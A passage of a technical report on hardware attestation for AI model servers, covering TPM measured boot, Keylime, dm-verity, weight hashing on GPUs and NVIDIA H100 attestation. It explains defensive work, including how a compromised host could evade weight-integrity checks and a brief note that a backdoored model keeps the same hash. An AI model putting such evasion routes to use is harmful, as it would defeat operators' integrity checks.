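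The CoRIM draft also specifies how a verifier should combine its inputs. The verifier first adds the device's claims to a working record, marked as coming from the device. If a manufacturer's reference value matches one of these claims, the verifier marks that the manufacturer agrees. Reference values that don't match any claim add nothing to the record. The final policy can then distinguish a claim that the manufacturer supports from one that comes only from the device. CoRIM is not yet a finished standard. It was in last call, the final round of comments within its Internet Engineering Task Force working group. The draft lists the open-source verifier Veraison as an implementation.

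The formats are of little use without manifests to put in them, and Unmitigated Risk argues that most manufacturers don't publish any. Fedorkow and colleagues say that suppliers must make signed reference values available, but manufacturers don't have to follow their document. There is also no public database of known-good TPM measurements, so each organisation records its own values from machines it believes to be clean. The Unmitigated Risk essay draws on its author's experience of deploying measured boot, including work at Google on making firmware releases publicly checkable, not on a survey of vendors. It recommends signed manifests with every firmware and operating system release, and a public log where outsiders can spot inconsistent manifests.

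NVIDIA's practice falls between the two extremes. For each software release, it publishes reference values in the CoRIM family's format for firmware modules, but NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* limits them to register values that stay the same across units and configurations. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025), last updated that December, shows how this limit applies to a switch tray, the part of a rack that holds the switch chips and a small computer to run them. That computer's TPM reports PCRs 0 to 7, but NVIDIA supplies reference values only for PCRs 0 and 7, which cover the core firmware and the secure boot policy. It supplies none for PCR 4, which records shim, GRUB and the kernel, perhaps partly because that register also records boot attempts, which can differ between machines.

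An operator who relies only on the published values can confirm that the tray ran NVIDIA's firmware and had the expected secure boot policy. To catch an outdated kernel that secure boot still accepts, the operator must record their own value for PCR 4 or check the individual entries in the log.

Unmitigated Risk ranks four policies from strictest to weakest: matching register values exactly, applying rules to log entries, comparing against a baseline that the operator's own security team has signed, and checking the TPM's identity without checking register values. The last confirms only that the quote came from a known chip. For the rented server, applying rules to log entries seems the best fit, with exact matching where the company controls the whole image or a vendor publishes the expected values.

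### Admission, release and quarantine

Armada's system uses the verifier's result to decide whether a server joins the pool of usable machines. A server that passes receives an identity certificate and moves to the Ready state. Otherwise, it gets no certificate and stays unprovisioned, so it can't receive customer work. Other services can rely on the certificate instead of examining the TPM themselves, but it will remain valid after the evidence behind it is out of date unless it expires soon or depends on further checks.

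In the rental example, a pass should release the key to the weights. The company must encrypt that key so that only the machine it checked can read it, but a quote by itself provides no encrypted channel. The Trusted Computing Group's draft uses a chain of signed statements to solve this. The vendor of the root of trust vouches for the root of trust's attestation key. The root of trust signs evidence about the measuring software and that software's key, and the measuring software signs evidence about the application and its key. If the whole chain checks out, the company can send the weights' key encrypted to the application's key. If the evidence weren't tied to the application's key, a host might present good evidence and have the weights' key delivered somewhere else.

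A failed check may mean an attack, or just that somebody installed an update before adding its hash to the policy. *Push-Model Attestation*, part of the documentation for the open-source verifier Keylime, distinguishes a "broken evidence chain" from a "policy violation". A broken chain suggests that the evidence itself is unsound, while a policy violation suggests that sound evidence describes a state nobody approved. An operator might withhold keys in both cases, but isolate the machine for a broken chain and check the maintenance records for a policy violation.

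When Keylime is configured so that machines contact it themselves, the verifier also handles machines that send nothing. It waits for five times its configured interval, then refuses further evidence from a silent machine until the machine registers again or an administrator reactivates it. According to SUSE's Linux documentation, Keylime can also run the operator's scripts when a machine fails attestation. Quarantine can stop new secrets and work from reaching the machine, but none of these measures recovers a key it already holds, and the company has to assume that an intruder may have copied whatever was there before.

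### Sealing a secret to the registers

A TPM can do a similar check without a verifier through sealing, which ties a secret to chosen register values. The TPM encrypts the secret so that only the same chip can decrypt it, and returns the encrypted secret to the host. It later decrypts the secret only if its registers match the chosen values. Disk encryption systems such as BitLocker on Windows and LUKS on Linux can use sealing to unlock a drive at start-up without a password.

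If the rented server seals its disk key to the toy value 970, an approved boot unlocks the disk. The malicious bootloader changes the register value to 650, so the disk stays locked. The legitimate firmware update changes it to 934, so the disk also stays locked and the administrator needs a recovery key. A TPM doesn't read event logs, so it can't distinguish an update from an attack. Lacko and Švenda found that the inconsistent measurements in some systemd versions prevented LUKS disks from unlocking even without an attack.

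One remedy is to seal the secret to a signing key instead of fixed register values. The TPM accepts any set of values that carries a valid signature from that key. The security team signs the new values before an update, so the TPM can still unseal the existing secret afterwards. Unmitigated Risk names System Transparency and pcr-oracle as projects that document or support the method. The signing key becomes as valuable as the secret, because whoever holds it can approve any boot. An old approval also remains valid unless the policy includes something like a version counter, so an attacker might return the machine to outdated software the team once signed.

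With remote verification, the company keeps the secret until it has examined fresh evidence, so it can apply its current policy, including a list of stolen machines or a warning issued that morning. A sealed secret is already on the machine, under a release rule fixed when it was sealed. The machine can open it without a network connection, which is useful for a boot disk, but nobody can withdraw permission if the server is stolen. The tutorial at broken-by-design.fr notes that full protection is impossible against attackers who open a TPM chip to extract its secrets, but that the operator can cut off a machine that has to attest online before it receives what it needs. For model weights on someone else's premises, that seems a good reason to keep the key remote and use sealing only for the server's own disk.

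### The state of open verifiers

Unmitigated Risk calls Keylime the most mature open-source attestation framework. It has three main components: an agent on each machine, a registrar that stores the agents' identities and the TPM makers' public keys, and a verifier that checks each machine repeatedly. Keylime can apply rules to the boot log and check the files that Linux measures while running. According to the same essay, the project advises that matching register values directly helps only "when the boot chain does not change often".

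In Keylime's original design, the verifier connects to every agent and asks for a quote, so each machine has to accept incoming connections before anyone knows whether it is trustworthy. Red Hat's *Agent driven attestation* (2026) describes a newer push model in which the agent contacts the verifier instead. The agent registers, proves that it holds its attestation key, agrees with the verifier on what evidence to send, and submits it. The verifier still chooses the nonce, the registers, and the time of the next check, so the agent gains no control over the test. Unlike the older model, push mode does not deliver encrypted keys and scripts to machines that pass, which keeps an attacker from using the attestation system to run code on them. A company that wants to release a model key after a push-mode check therefore needs a separate key server.

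Red Hat announced in April 2026 that it supports Keylime's push mode in version 10.2 of its enterprise Linux, while Keylime's documentation labels push mode experimental and the older pull mode stable. Both can be accurate, since a distributor may support one tested version while the project reserves the right to change the interface. Development continues, and AlmaLinux's *Rebase to Keylime release v7.14.3* records the distribution's move to a 2026 release.

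The verifier is itself a server that an attacker can target. Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:2298* (2026) fixed a flaw in Keylime that it rated critical. A missing check on client certificates let unauthorised users perform administrative operations. Someone with administrative control of a verifier may be able to change which machines it monitors or what it accepts, without tampering with a TPM or forging a quote.

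## Can the registers show which model and serving code are running?

The boot record described so far ends at the kernel. The company that rents the server also needs to know what starts afterwards, especially the serving code, which runs the model on incoming requests, and the weights that this code loads. The company's customers may also want proof of which software will read the private documents they send to the model. The TPM standard reserves no register for models, but the firmware leaves PCRs 8 to 15 to the operating system, and the chain of measurements can continue there as long as each measured program measures what it loads next.

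### Measuring a whole image or disk

On the Ubuntu machine described earlier, GRUB recorded each command and file separately. A unified kernel image avoids this by packing the kernel, the initial ramdisk and usually the kernel's command line into a single file that the firmware can start directly, so one hash in PCR 4 covers all of them. Edgeless Systems measures these parts in Continuum, its software for serving language models in confidential virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a user can work out the expected value of PCR 4 offline. PCRs 0 to 3 hold measurements of Azure's closed firmware, which a user can at best compare with values seen before. Edgeless warns that a policy that requires such values will lock machines out when Azure changes them.

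The kernel still has to load programs and data from a disk. Linux can check a read-only disk with dm-verity, which divides the disk into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of hashes until a single root hash remains. If the company's model has 70 billion parameters stored at 2 bytes each, it takes up 140 GB, or about 34 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. Each block can hold 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so four levels of hash blocks connect the data to the root. When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it, checks up to four hash blocks above it, and returns an error if any hash doesn't match.

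The company therefore needs only the 32-byte root hash in the boot record to cover every file on the disk. It can put the root hash on the command line inside the unified kernel image, or have measured start-up code extend it into another register. The kernel checks each block as it reads it, so the server doesn't have to hash 140 GB before starting.

### Measuring files as Linux opens them

A fixed disk suits a server built for one job, but files on a general-purpose machine change too often for a single root hash. The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) measures individual files instead. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, from the IMA documentation, describes how it works. The administrator writes a policy that selects files, such as every program that runs. When a process first opens a selected file, the kernel hashes it, adds an entry to IMA's log and extends PCR 10. The first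 entry in the log is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the log to the preceding boot. IMA can also block access to a file with the wrong hash or signature, much as secure boot blocks a bootloader.

A verifier can't compare PCR 10 with one fixed value because the register's final value depends on the order of the measurements, as in the toy register, and that order varies. Linux starts many services in parallel, and ten services that each cause one measurement could produce 3,628,800 different legitimate orders. A participant in a 2023 kernel mailing-list discussion, *IMA Log Snapshotting Design Proposal*, concluded that tying secrets to this register is futile because its value is unpredictable even on a sound machine. The set of measured files also varies, for instance when an administrator logs in and runs a tool.

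The verifier has to use the log instead. Since Linux may add entries after the TPM has signed the quote, the verifier replays the log only until the computed value matches the quoted one, as the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* describes. It then applies a policy to the entries. Linux can also start a new kernel without restarting the hardware or resetting PCR 10, in which case the verifier needs the logs of both kernels. If the old kernel measures anything between loading the new one and handing over control, those entries are lost, and even an uncompromised server can fail the check.

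IMA could measure a weights file too, if the policy selected it, but the log would not show which model is in use. By default, IMA records each hash only once. If the server loads model A, then model B, then model A again, the log lists A and B once each, as it would if B were still loaded. A register has the same limitation, because it has no operation for recording that a program has stopped.

### An application that measures itself: BlindLlama

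An application can extend a register with the hash of its code, its container image (a package holding a program and its libraries) or its weights. This value alone proves little, because a dishonest server could extend the register with the published hash of an approved model and then load a different one. The verifier must first confirm from the earlier registers that the machine booted an image whose code measures the weights it actually loads.

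The application also has to avoid registers that other software uses. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists the registers each Linux component uses and warns that sharing a register is likely to cause trouble, particularly if the programs keep separate logs. systemd works around the shortage of registers by using extra ones in the TPM's permanent memory. It allows the first write to such a register only from the initial ramdisk, so that a later program can't delete the register, recreate it and fill it with a false history.

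BlindLlama, which the Paris start-up Mithril Security began in 2023, was an early attempt to measure a language model in this way. According to Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, the server extends registers with hashes of the serving code, the weights and its TLS certificate, which identifies the server's end of an encrypted web connection. The user's software checks a quote of these registers before it sends any data. The company's *Introducing BlindLlama, Zero-Trust AI APIs With Privacy Guarantees & Traceability* explains that without the certificate's hash, a malicious server could pass on a genuine server's quote and collect the user's data itself. The hash lets the user's software confirm that its connection ends at the measured machine.

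The second version simplified the record. Mithril Security's *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023) describes a unified kernel image measured into PCR 4 and the root hash of a dm-verity disk measured into PCR 15. The disk contains the weights, the containers and part of the network rules. The client also requires PCRs 12 and 13 to be zero, which rules out additions to the kernel's command line and the operating system. The weights on the disk are compiled for one type of GPU, so the same Llama 2 model compiled for another type would have a different hash. A user who knows only the hash of Meta's published weights can't compare it with the disk's root hash, and has to repeat the conversion or trust whoever did it.

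The design depended heavily on Azure, which supplied both the isolation between virtual machines and the virtual TPM, a software TPM. Mithril Security's announcement says that the cloud provider endorses the TPM's signature, but the company's documentation warns that Azure had not signed an endorsement for the attestation key. Without an endorsement, a user can't confirm that a quote came from a real Azure TPM.

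BlindLlama seems to have remained a prototype. According to its roadmap, Mithril Security planned to leave attestation out of the first release, which would serve the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and add it in the next. The last recorded change to the second version's code was in March 2025, and Mithril Security's project page, *Welcome to BlindLlama!*, still warns visitors not to test it with confidential information. Millet explains in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that the company chose a virtual TPM as a workaround because no NVIDIA GPU with confidential computing was available when it started.

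Such GPUs now exist, and newer systems combine the measured image with stronger isolation. Continuum runs its image in a confidential virtual machine, checks each GPU's own attestation, and releases the secrets needed to decrypt users' requests only to machines that pass attestation. Such protection need not slow a large model much. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1% added delay for a chat system with a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, although its code is an unaudited research prototype.

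### What it costs to hash the weights

A plain hash of the company's 140 GB of weights takes 70 seconds if a processor hashes 2 GB per second. That rate is an assumption, and the actual rate depends on the processor and the hash function. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing an 8.6 GB model with 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds on a processor, or about 0.33 GB per second. At that rate, the company's model would take about seven minutes. A minute or so at start-up may be acceptable for a server that then runs for weeks, but it is a burden for an operator who switches models often or adds servers when demand rises.

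Hashing is slow partly because an ordinary hash function processes a file in sequence, and each step needs the previous result. Like dm-verity, Sentry instead uses a tree of hashes, which it computes on the GPU after the weights arrive. Each GPU thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes, and a second program then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to run models, scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of hashing them. Copying all the layers into one place first doubled the memory needed. Hashing them in place was usually fastest and took only 54 MB of extra memory for the largest model. Hashing each layer separately was slower but shows which layers have changed after fine-tuning.

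The in-place method ran between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on the processor. The gain was smallest for SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it, but still reached 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. If the 26-second figure and the 269-fold gain are for the same hash function, the GPU needed about a tenth of a second, and 140 GB would take under two seconds at the same rate. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters. The processor hashed in sequence, so a tree hash spread over its 64 cores would probably have narrowed the gap. The root of a tree hash differs from the ordinary hash of the same file, so the model's publisher would have to supply a reference value computed with the same block size.

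Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs propose a similar system for models above 100 GB in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They wrote SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs for Intel GPUs and connected them to PyTorch and to Atlas, a tool that records a model's history. For models too large for one GPU, they describe hashing the weights in pieces or having several GPUs each hash a share. Their comparison lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities that depend on Intel TDX Connect, which is meant to extend a confidential virtual machine's protection to attached devices such as GPUs. The system they built therefore computes hashes faster but provides no hardware evidence that a GPU computed them correctly.

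They state that the time to check a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds, which fits Sentry's measurements. Their claim of less than a millisecond per gigabyte is harder to accept, because it would be more than ten times faster than even the favourable estimate above and close to the limit set by GPU memory speed.

### When the copy in memory changes

Suppose the server hashes the weights file correctly, extends the register and produces a valid quote. It then copies the weights from disk to the host's memory and on to the GPUs, which may use that copy for weeks. The quote is evidence about the running model only if nobody changes the copy. An intruder who controls the host's software, or a malicious device with direct access to memory, may be able to change it. The GPUs would then run an altered model while the quote still matched the approved one. Security engineers call this the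 gap between time of check and time of use.

IMA can flag some files that may have changed since they were measured. It logs a violation if a process opens a file for writing while another process has it open for reading. A verifier should reject a weights file with such an entry. However, according to the IMA documentation, any change to memory after the file's first access is out of scope.

Even when nobody tampers with memory, the loading code can record a hash that doesn't match the weights it loads. Spoczynski and Melara's sample loader reads and hashes the model file, then calls PyTorch's ordinary loading function, which opens the file again. If someone replaced the file between the two reads, the loader would record the approved hash but load different weights. Loading the model from the same bytes that were hashed would prevent this, as would loading it from a dm-verity disk, where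 the kernel checks each block as it is read.

Sentry narrows the gap further by hashing the weights in GPU memory, where the model uses them. Tampering on the disk, on the network or on the way to the GPU therefore changes the hash. However, Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running Sentry is honest. The host starts every program on the GPU, so a compromised host could skip the hashing and report the expected value, or alter the weights afterwards. They suggest combining Sentry with confidential computing on the GPU, which would restrict what the host can reach. Confidential computing seems the most useful of the available defences for the rented server, because it protects the weights in GPU memory for as long as they are in use, while a hash describes them only at the moment it is computed.

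Another reply is to measure repeatedly. Spoczynski and Melara give the example of a monitor that checks a model every 30 seconds. A processor that needs 70 seconds per pass could not keep up. Eight GPUs that each hold an eighth of the 140 GB could finish in about 0.2 seconds if they matched Sentry's best rate, which is less than 1% of the interval. Repeated checks catch a lasting change, but an intruder could alter the weights just after one check and restore them before the next. Checking at random times makes this harder for an outsider, but it helps much less against a compromised host, which has to start each check and so has warning of it.

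### Following the program as it runs

Measurements of files also don't show whether a program followed its intended path. An attacker who exploits a memory bug can make an unmodified program jump to the wrong instructions. Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes and sends it to a verifier, which holds a map of the permitted jumps. Earlier systems did this only for the main processor. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the GPU and to the point where the processor hands work to the GPU.

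A GPU runs thousands of threads, and writing a record for each would overwhelm the system. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose active threads all execute the same instruction, so WarpGuard has one thread write the record for the whole group. This cuts the number of records by up to a factor of 32. When threads in a group take different branches, each branch gets its own record. WarpGuard also records which GPU program the processor launched, where in the processor's code the launch occurred, and how many threads it used. With a policy for each launch point, the verifier can detect when one legitimate GPU program runs in place of another, which it could not do with separate processor and GPU records.

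Lindenmeier and colleagues tested a prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. They reproduced a published attack that overwrites a return address in GPU memory, and the verifier flagged the illegal jump. Recording only the start of each function slowed eight image-processing models by 1.9 to 6.9 times. Recording every basic block, a run of instructions with no branch inside it, slowed them by 15.5 to 120 times, and one object detector fell to 0.22 queries per second. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Hardware tracing keeps the slowdown below 5% on some processors, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

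This method would not protect the weights, because weights are data and a model with altered weights can run exactly the same GPU instructions as the original. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data on the GPU. They also trust the operating system, the GPU drivers and NVIDIA's CUDA software, so the method doesn't address an intruder who controls the host. It also doesn't cover GPU programs compiled while the application runs, which PyTorch can produce.

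The prototype is incomplete. It collects the processor's records but doesn't check them, and a person has to compare the recorded launches with the policy. It stores its GPU records in memory that a hijacked GPU program might overwrite, and it identifies GPU programs with a fast 64-bit hash not designed to resist deliberate collisions. WarpGuard shows that a verifier can check GPU execution paths, which could matter for a robot with a fixed set of small models, but it is far from something the company could run on a busy language-model server.

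### What a matching weight hash leaves open

If the measured image is sound, the weight hash matches, and isolation has kept the copy intact, the company knows which base model the server loaded. But the answers users receive also depend on other inputs. An operator can place hidden instructions before each user's message, so the same weights may act as a tutor or a salesman. The root hash covers those instructions if they are on the measured disk, but not if the serving code fetches them from a database. The same applies to sampling settings, which control how the server picks each next word from the model's probabilities. In BlindLlama's second version, the limit on the answer's length and the words that end it arrive with each request, so no measurement taken at start-up can include them.

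Adapters are a more serious omission. An adapter, such as one made with the widely used method LoRA, is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original file, so the base model's hash still matches after the server loads one. Spoczynski and Melara argue that a verifier needs hashes of both the base model and the adapter, and a record that binds them together. They also argue that current attestation systems can't efficiently cover models, adapters and prompt templates that a server combines as it runs. The company could instead approve only serving code that rejects adapters or measures each one before loading it.

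A matching hash doesn't show that the model behaves well. If someone trained in a backdoor, so that a certain phrase triggers harmful output, the file still has the same hash every time it is checked. Mithril Security's AICert tries to document how a model was trained by using TPMs to certify which data and code produced its weights. According to Millet, it supports only fine-tuning and doesn't audit the data or code for backdoors, so someone still has to examine both.

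## How does a GPU attest to its own firmware and security mode?

The TPM's registers can hold measurements of the host's software and the weights on its disk, but the model runs on GPUs, which have their own processors, memory and firmware. These registers record only the measurements that other components extend into them, and the boot record described so far does not necessarily include a measurement of the GPUs' firmware.

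Some entries in that record relate to the GPU but don't show what firmware it is running. A graphics card may carry a UEFI driver, which the host's firmware records in PCR 2, but the host's processor runs that driver, not the GPU. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's evaluation of NVIDIA H100 GPUs on Google Cloud, explains that NVIDIA's driver loads some of the GPU's firmware from a file on the host. A dm-verity root hash would cover that file but would not show that the GPU received it. The hash also would not cover the VBIOS, the basic firmware stored with the GPU.

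The company that rents the server needs each GPU to sign a statement of its firmware version with a key the host can't use. If the host simply read the versions and extended them into the TPM, an intruder who controls the host could replace them before they reached the TPM.

### From a fused key to a signed report

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) gives NVIDIA's own account of how its first GPU with confidential computing attests to its firmware and security mode. NVIDIA burns a private identity key into fuses in each H100, where it stays for the life of the chip. NVIDIA keeps the public key and says it destroys every other copy of the private key during manufacture. No outsider can check this remotely, so the key is part of the GPU's root of trust. NVIDIA says its newer Blackwell GPUs also have a fused signing key, which is never exposed to software, firmware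 or the host.

The GPU signs its evidence with an attestation key, which it generates each time the whole chip resets. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. This makes enrolment simpler than with a TPM, because the verifier can follow a chain of certificates instead of using credential activation.

The GPU also has its own secure boot, which runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Its hardware then blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. The attestation report is still necessary because an old version with a known flaw may also have a valid signature.

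For the rented server, the process runs as follows:

1. The host switches the GPU into confidential computing mode and resets it. The GPU blocks access to its memory until it has erased the previous contents.
2. The company's confidential virtual machine starts and loads NVIDIA's driver. The driver contacts the GPU using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard by which a device proves its identity and reports its measurements.
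3. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret session key, which will encrypt the traffic between them.
4. The attestation software sends the GPU a nonce of at least 128 bits. The GPU puts the nonce in a report with its measurements and signs the report with the attestation key.
5. The software passes the report, the nonce and the GPU's certificates to a verifier.

Step 3 uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret over a connection that others can watch. For example, the driver and GPU might publicly agree on 5 and 23. The driver picks a secret power, 6, and sends the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23, which is 8. The GPU picks its own secret power, 15, and sends the remainder when 5^15 is divided by 23, which is 19. The driver then raises 19 to the power 6, the GPU raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 2, which is their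 shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19 but neither secret power. Anyone could break this example by trying every power, but real exchanges use values far too large for that.

In SPDM, the device signs the exchange so the driver can confirm that the GPU holding the certified key is at the other end. Without that signature, an intruder between the two could run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU. This protection matters because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory, so the driver has to encrypt the weights and leave them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the hypervisor can also read. The GPU then copies the weights from the buffer and decrypts them.

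According to Nertney, NVIDIA's attestation software generates the nonce. If that software runs inside the rented virtual machine, the virtual machine can use the nonce to check that the report is new, but the company still depends on the virtual machine's software. The company should supply the nonce itself or attest the virtual machine before relying on the result.

### Certificates and reference manifests

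The verifier first checks the report's signature with the public attestation key. It then follows the certificates from that key to the GPU's identity key and, through one or more intermediate certificates, to NVIDIA's root certificate. A complete chain shows that NVIDIA certified the GPU, but the key may have leaked since then, so the verifier also checks NVIDIA's revocation service for withdrawn certificates. This request includes its own nonce so that an attacker can't replay a response from before a certificate was withdrawn.

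The verifier next examines the measurements. Unlike a TPM, the GPU reports each measurement separately, with an index number, so the verifier can compare them one by one without replaying an event log.

The expected values come from two signed reference integrity manifests that NVIDIA publishes for each release, one for the VBIOS version and one for the driver version. For example, if a report contains five measurements, and the driver manifest gives values for indexes 1, 2 and 4 while the VBIOS manifest gives values for 3 and 5, the verifier can check all five. If both manifests gave an active value for index 3, the verifier could not determine which to use, so NVIDIA's software treats such an overlap as an error.

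According to CENSUS, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads into it. It does not measure the driver itself, which runs on the host's processor inside the virtual machine, so the name "driver manifest" is misleading. A malicious driver could load the correct firmware, obtain a report that passes verification, and then interfere with the session's encryption. Evidence about the driver has to come from the processor's side, for example from a measured kernel image and a dm-verity disk. The company therefore needs evidence from both the GPU and the processor before it releases the key to the weights.

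### What the claims establish

The verifier expresses its result as a list of claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines them, and these are the most important in version 3.0:

| Claim | What a good value establishes |
|---|---|
| Report certificate chain is valid | NVIDIA certified the signing key, and the certificates have not expired or lost their validity through revocation |
| Firmware identifier matches | The certificate and the report refer to the same firmware |
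| Report signature is verified | Nobody altered the report after the GPU signed it |
| Nonce matches | The GPU made the report in response to this request |
| Manifest signatures are verified | The reference values are the ones their publisher signed |
| Manifest versions match | The reference values are for the driver and VBIOS versions that the GPU gave |
| Measurement result (`measres`) | The GPU's measurements match the reference values |
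| Secure boot (`secboot`) | The GPU's own secure boot is on |
| Debug status (`dbgstat`) | The GPU's debugging facilities are off |
| Hardware model and identifier (`hwmodel`, `ueid`) | Which type of GPU signed, and which individual one |

The company should read the individual claims as well as the overall claim about whether attestation succeeded. Nertney explains that NVIDIA's remote service can apply a policy for cases where some measurements don't match but the verifier knows why, so a company that wants an exact match should check the measurement result directly. NVIDIA also issues a warning if it has put a certificate on hold, and the company has to decide in advance whether to withhold the key when it gets a warning.

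The debug status matters because the H100 has three modes. With confidential computing off, the GPU encrypts nothing. With it on, the GPU encrypts its traffic with the host and disables its debugging port and performance counters. The developer mode also encrypts traffic but leaves the counters on so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. The counters could reveal something about the model or its inputs, so this mode is unsuitable for the company's weights.

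NVIDIA's list has no separate claim for confidential computing mode. In CENSUS's test, software in the virtual machine checked that confidential computing was on, that the GPU was not in developer mode, and that the GPU was "ready", which the driver requires before running any work. The report did not include the ready state, so a remote company could learn of it only by trusting the virtual machine's software.

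The definition of the claim about the GPU's architecture is also probably out of date. It accepts only Ampere and Hopper, two older generations, although NVIDIA says elsewhere that attestation covers Blackwell. Anyone writing a policy should test this claim on the hardware.

One optional claim lists identifiers of the switches connected to the GPU. A verifier can use such records to check all eight GPUs together, as a later section explains.

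### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) appraises reports, and the other two supply reference manifests and revocation status. A user can send a GPU's report to NRAS or run NVIDIA's verifier software locally.

NRAS performs the checks described above and returns a token, a signed list of claims with an expiry time. The company checks the token's signature against public keys that NVIDIA publishes, confirms the nonce, and applies its own policy. According to Nertney, the service also guards against replay by storing each nonce for 24 hours after processing it. But in that design each server instance keeps its own record, and one instance might accept a nonce that another has already processed, so the company still has to check the nonce itself.

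With local checking, the company doesn't have to trust NRAS to compare the measurements correctly, and an outage of NRAS can't stop its servers from starting. But the company has to trust the machine that runs the verifier. If that machine is the rented server, an intruder who has taken over its software could change the result from fail to pass. A verifier on the company's own premises avoids that problem.

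Local checking can also use saved manifests and revocation lists, so it works at sites with no internet connection. Nertney warns that the saved data may be out of date. If NVIDIA revoked a certificate yesterday but the site last updated its list a month ago, the local verifier will still accept the certificate.

Either way, the company places a lot of trust in NVIDIA, which puts the key into the GPU, operates the certificate authority, writes the firmware and publishes the measurements that count as good. A matching measurement shows that the firmware is NVIDIA's, but most of that firmware is closed, so few people outside NVIDIA can judge whether it is safe. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, point out that users can easily turn on the protection, while security researchers face proprietary components and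 undocumented functions.

### What CENSUS found on Google Cloud

The CENSUS evaluation tested whether a user could check a processor and a GPU together, using early-access virtual machines with an Intel server processor and an H100. Intel's service for checking both at once did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so the evaluation used a custom server that attested them separately. The server sent the processor's evidence, which included a hash of the server's certificate, over an unencrypted connection. The client then opened an encrypted connection for the GPU's evidence and checked that the server presented the same certificate. A later section examines how firmly this ties a GPU report to one virtual machine.

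The basic attestation checks worked as expected, and the main concerns were about how much trust the vendors required. According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private key that a processor uses to certify its attestation key, so Intel could re-sign a tampered report and the certificate chain would still be valid. CENSUS calls this unlikely because Intel would have to act maliciously, but a verifier that checked only the certificates could not detect it.

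This finding does not apply directly to NVIDIA, which says it keeps no copies of its GPUs' private keys. But because NVIDIA is the certificate authority, it could create a new key outside any GPU and certify it as genuine if it were dishonest or legally compelled.

CENSUS also found that users could unintentionally shift their trust from the hardware to an online service. Intel's appraisal service, like NVIDIA's, returns a signed token. A user who accepts the token without comparing its contents with the original evidence relies entirely on the service. CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service during its tests and reported it to Intel, which suggests that honest mistakes are a more immediate reason to make the comparison than malice.

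Some reference values were also impossible to verify independently. Google supplied a signed copy of the virtual machine's firmware but not its source code, so a user could match the measurement without knowing what the firmware did. Intel provided no way to rebuild the module that isolates its confidential virtual machines and confirm the module's hash. The team did rebuild the Intel program that signs the processor's evidence and got the expected hash, so vendors can make such components checkable by publishing the source and a repeatable build process.

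The team also could not divide the GPU between several users, and an NVIDIA driver newer than the one in the deployment guide crashed the virtual machine's kernel. The team tested an early-access product in April 2025, so later versions may behave differently. The separation between the GPU's firmware and the host's driver is more likely to last because it is part of the design.

### Recording the GPU's answer in the TPM

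During boot, the host's firmware can also open an SPDM exchange with a device, check its certificates and signature, and extend the device's measurements into the TPM's registers. A TPM quote then covers both the host and the device.

The Trusted Computing Group's firmware profile defines event types for these measurements, and EDK II includes code that uses them:

| Event type | PCR | What the firmware records |
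|---|---|---|
| `EV_EFI_SPDM_FIRMWARE_BLOB` | 2 | The device's measurements of its firmware |
| `EV_EFI_SPDM_FIRMWARE_CONFIG` | 3 | The device's measurements of its configuration |
| `EV_EFI_SPDM_DEVICE_POLICY` | 7 | The authorities whose device certificates the host accepts |
| `EV_EFI_SPDM_DEVICE_AUTHORITY` | 7 | The authority that verified this device |

EDK II also uses `EV_EFI_SPDM_DEVICE_BLOB` and `EV_EFI_SPDM_DEVICE_CONFIG` as newer names for the first two types, so software that reads the log may show either the old or the new names. Each device's certificate is unique, so the firmware can extend it into the TPM's permanent memory instead of a PCR.

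This approach suits network cards and storage controllers, whose makers may not run an attestation service. It also allows sealing, which keeps a disk locked if a device's firmware changes. But the company has to trust the host's firmware to request the device's measurements and record them correctly, whereas the company can check a GPU's signed report itself. The record also dates from boot, so it would miss the part of the GPU's firmware that NVIDIA's driver loads after the operating system has started.

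NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists devices that can already respond to attestation requests: the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network chips, the BlueField-3 network processor and the NVLink 6 switch chip. They respond over a protocol that management controllers commonly use to communicate with server components. This does not show that the host's firmware queries them or extends their responses into a PCR.

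There seems to be no published evidence that any production AI server records its GPUs' SPDM measurements in this way, and no published count of servers that do so for other devices, so a buyer can't assume that PCRs 2 and 3 cover the GPUs. A particular server's event log can show whether they do, because it contains the event types above if the firmware recorded any device.

### Which accelerators offer attestation

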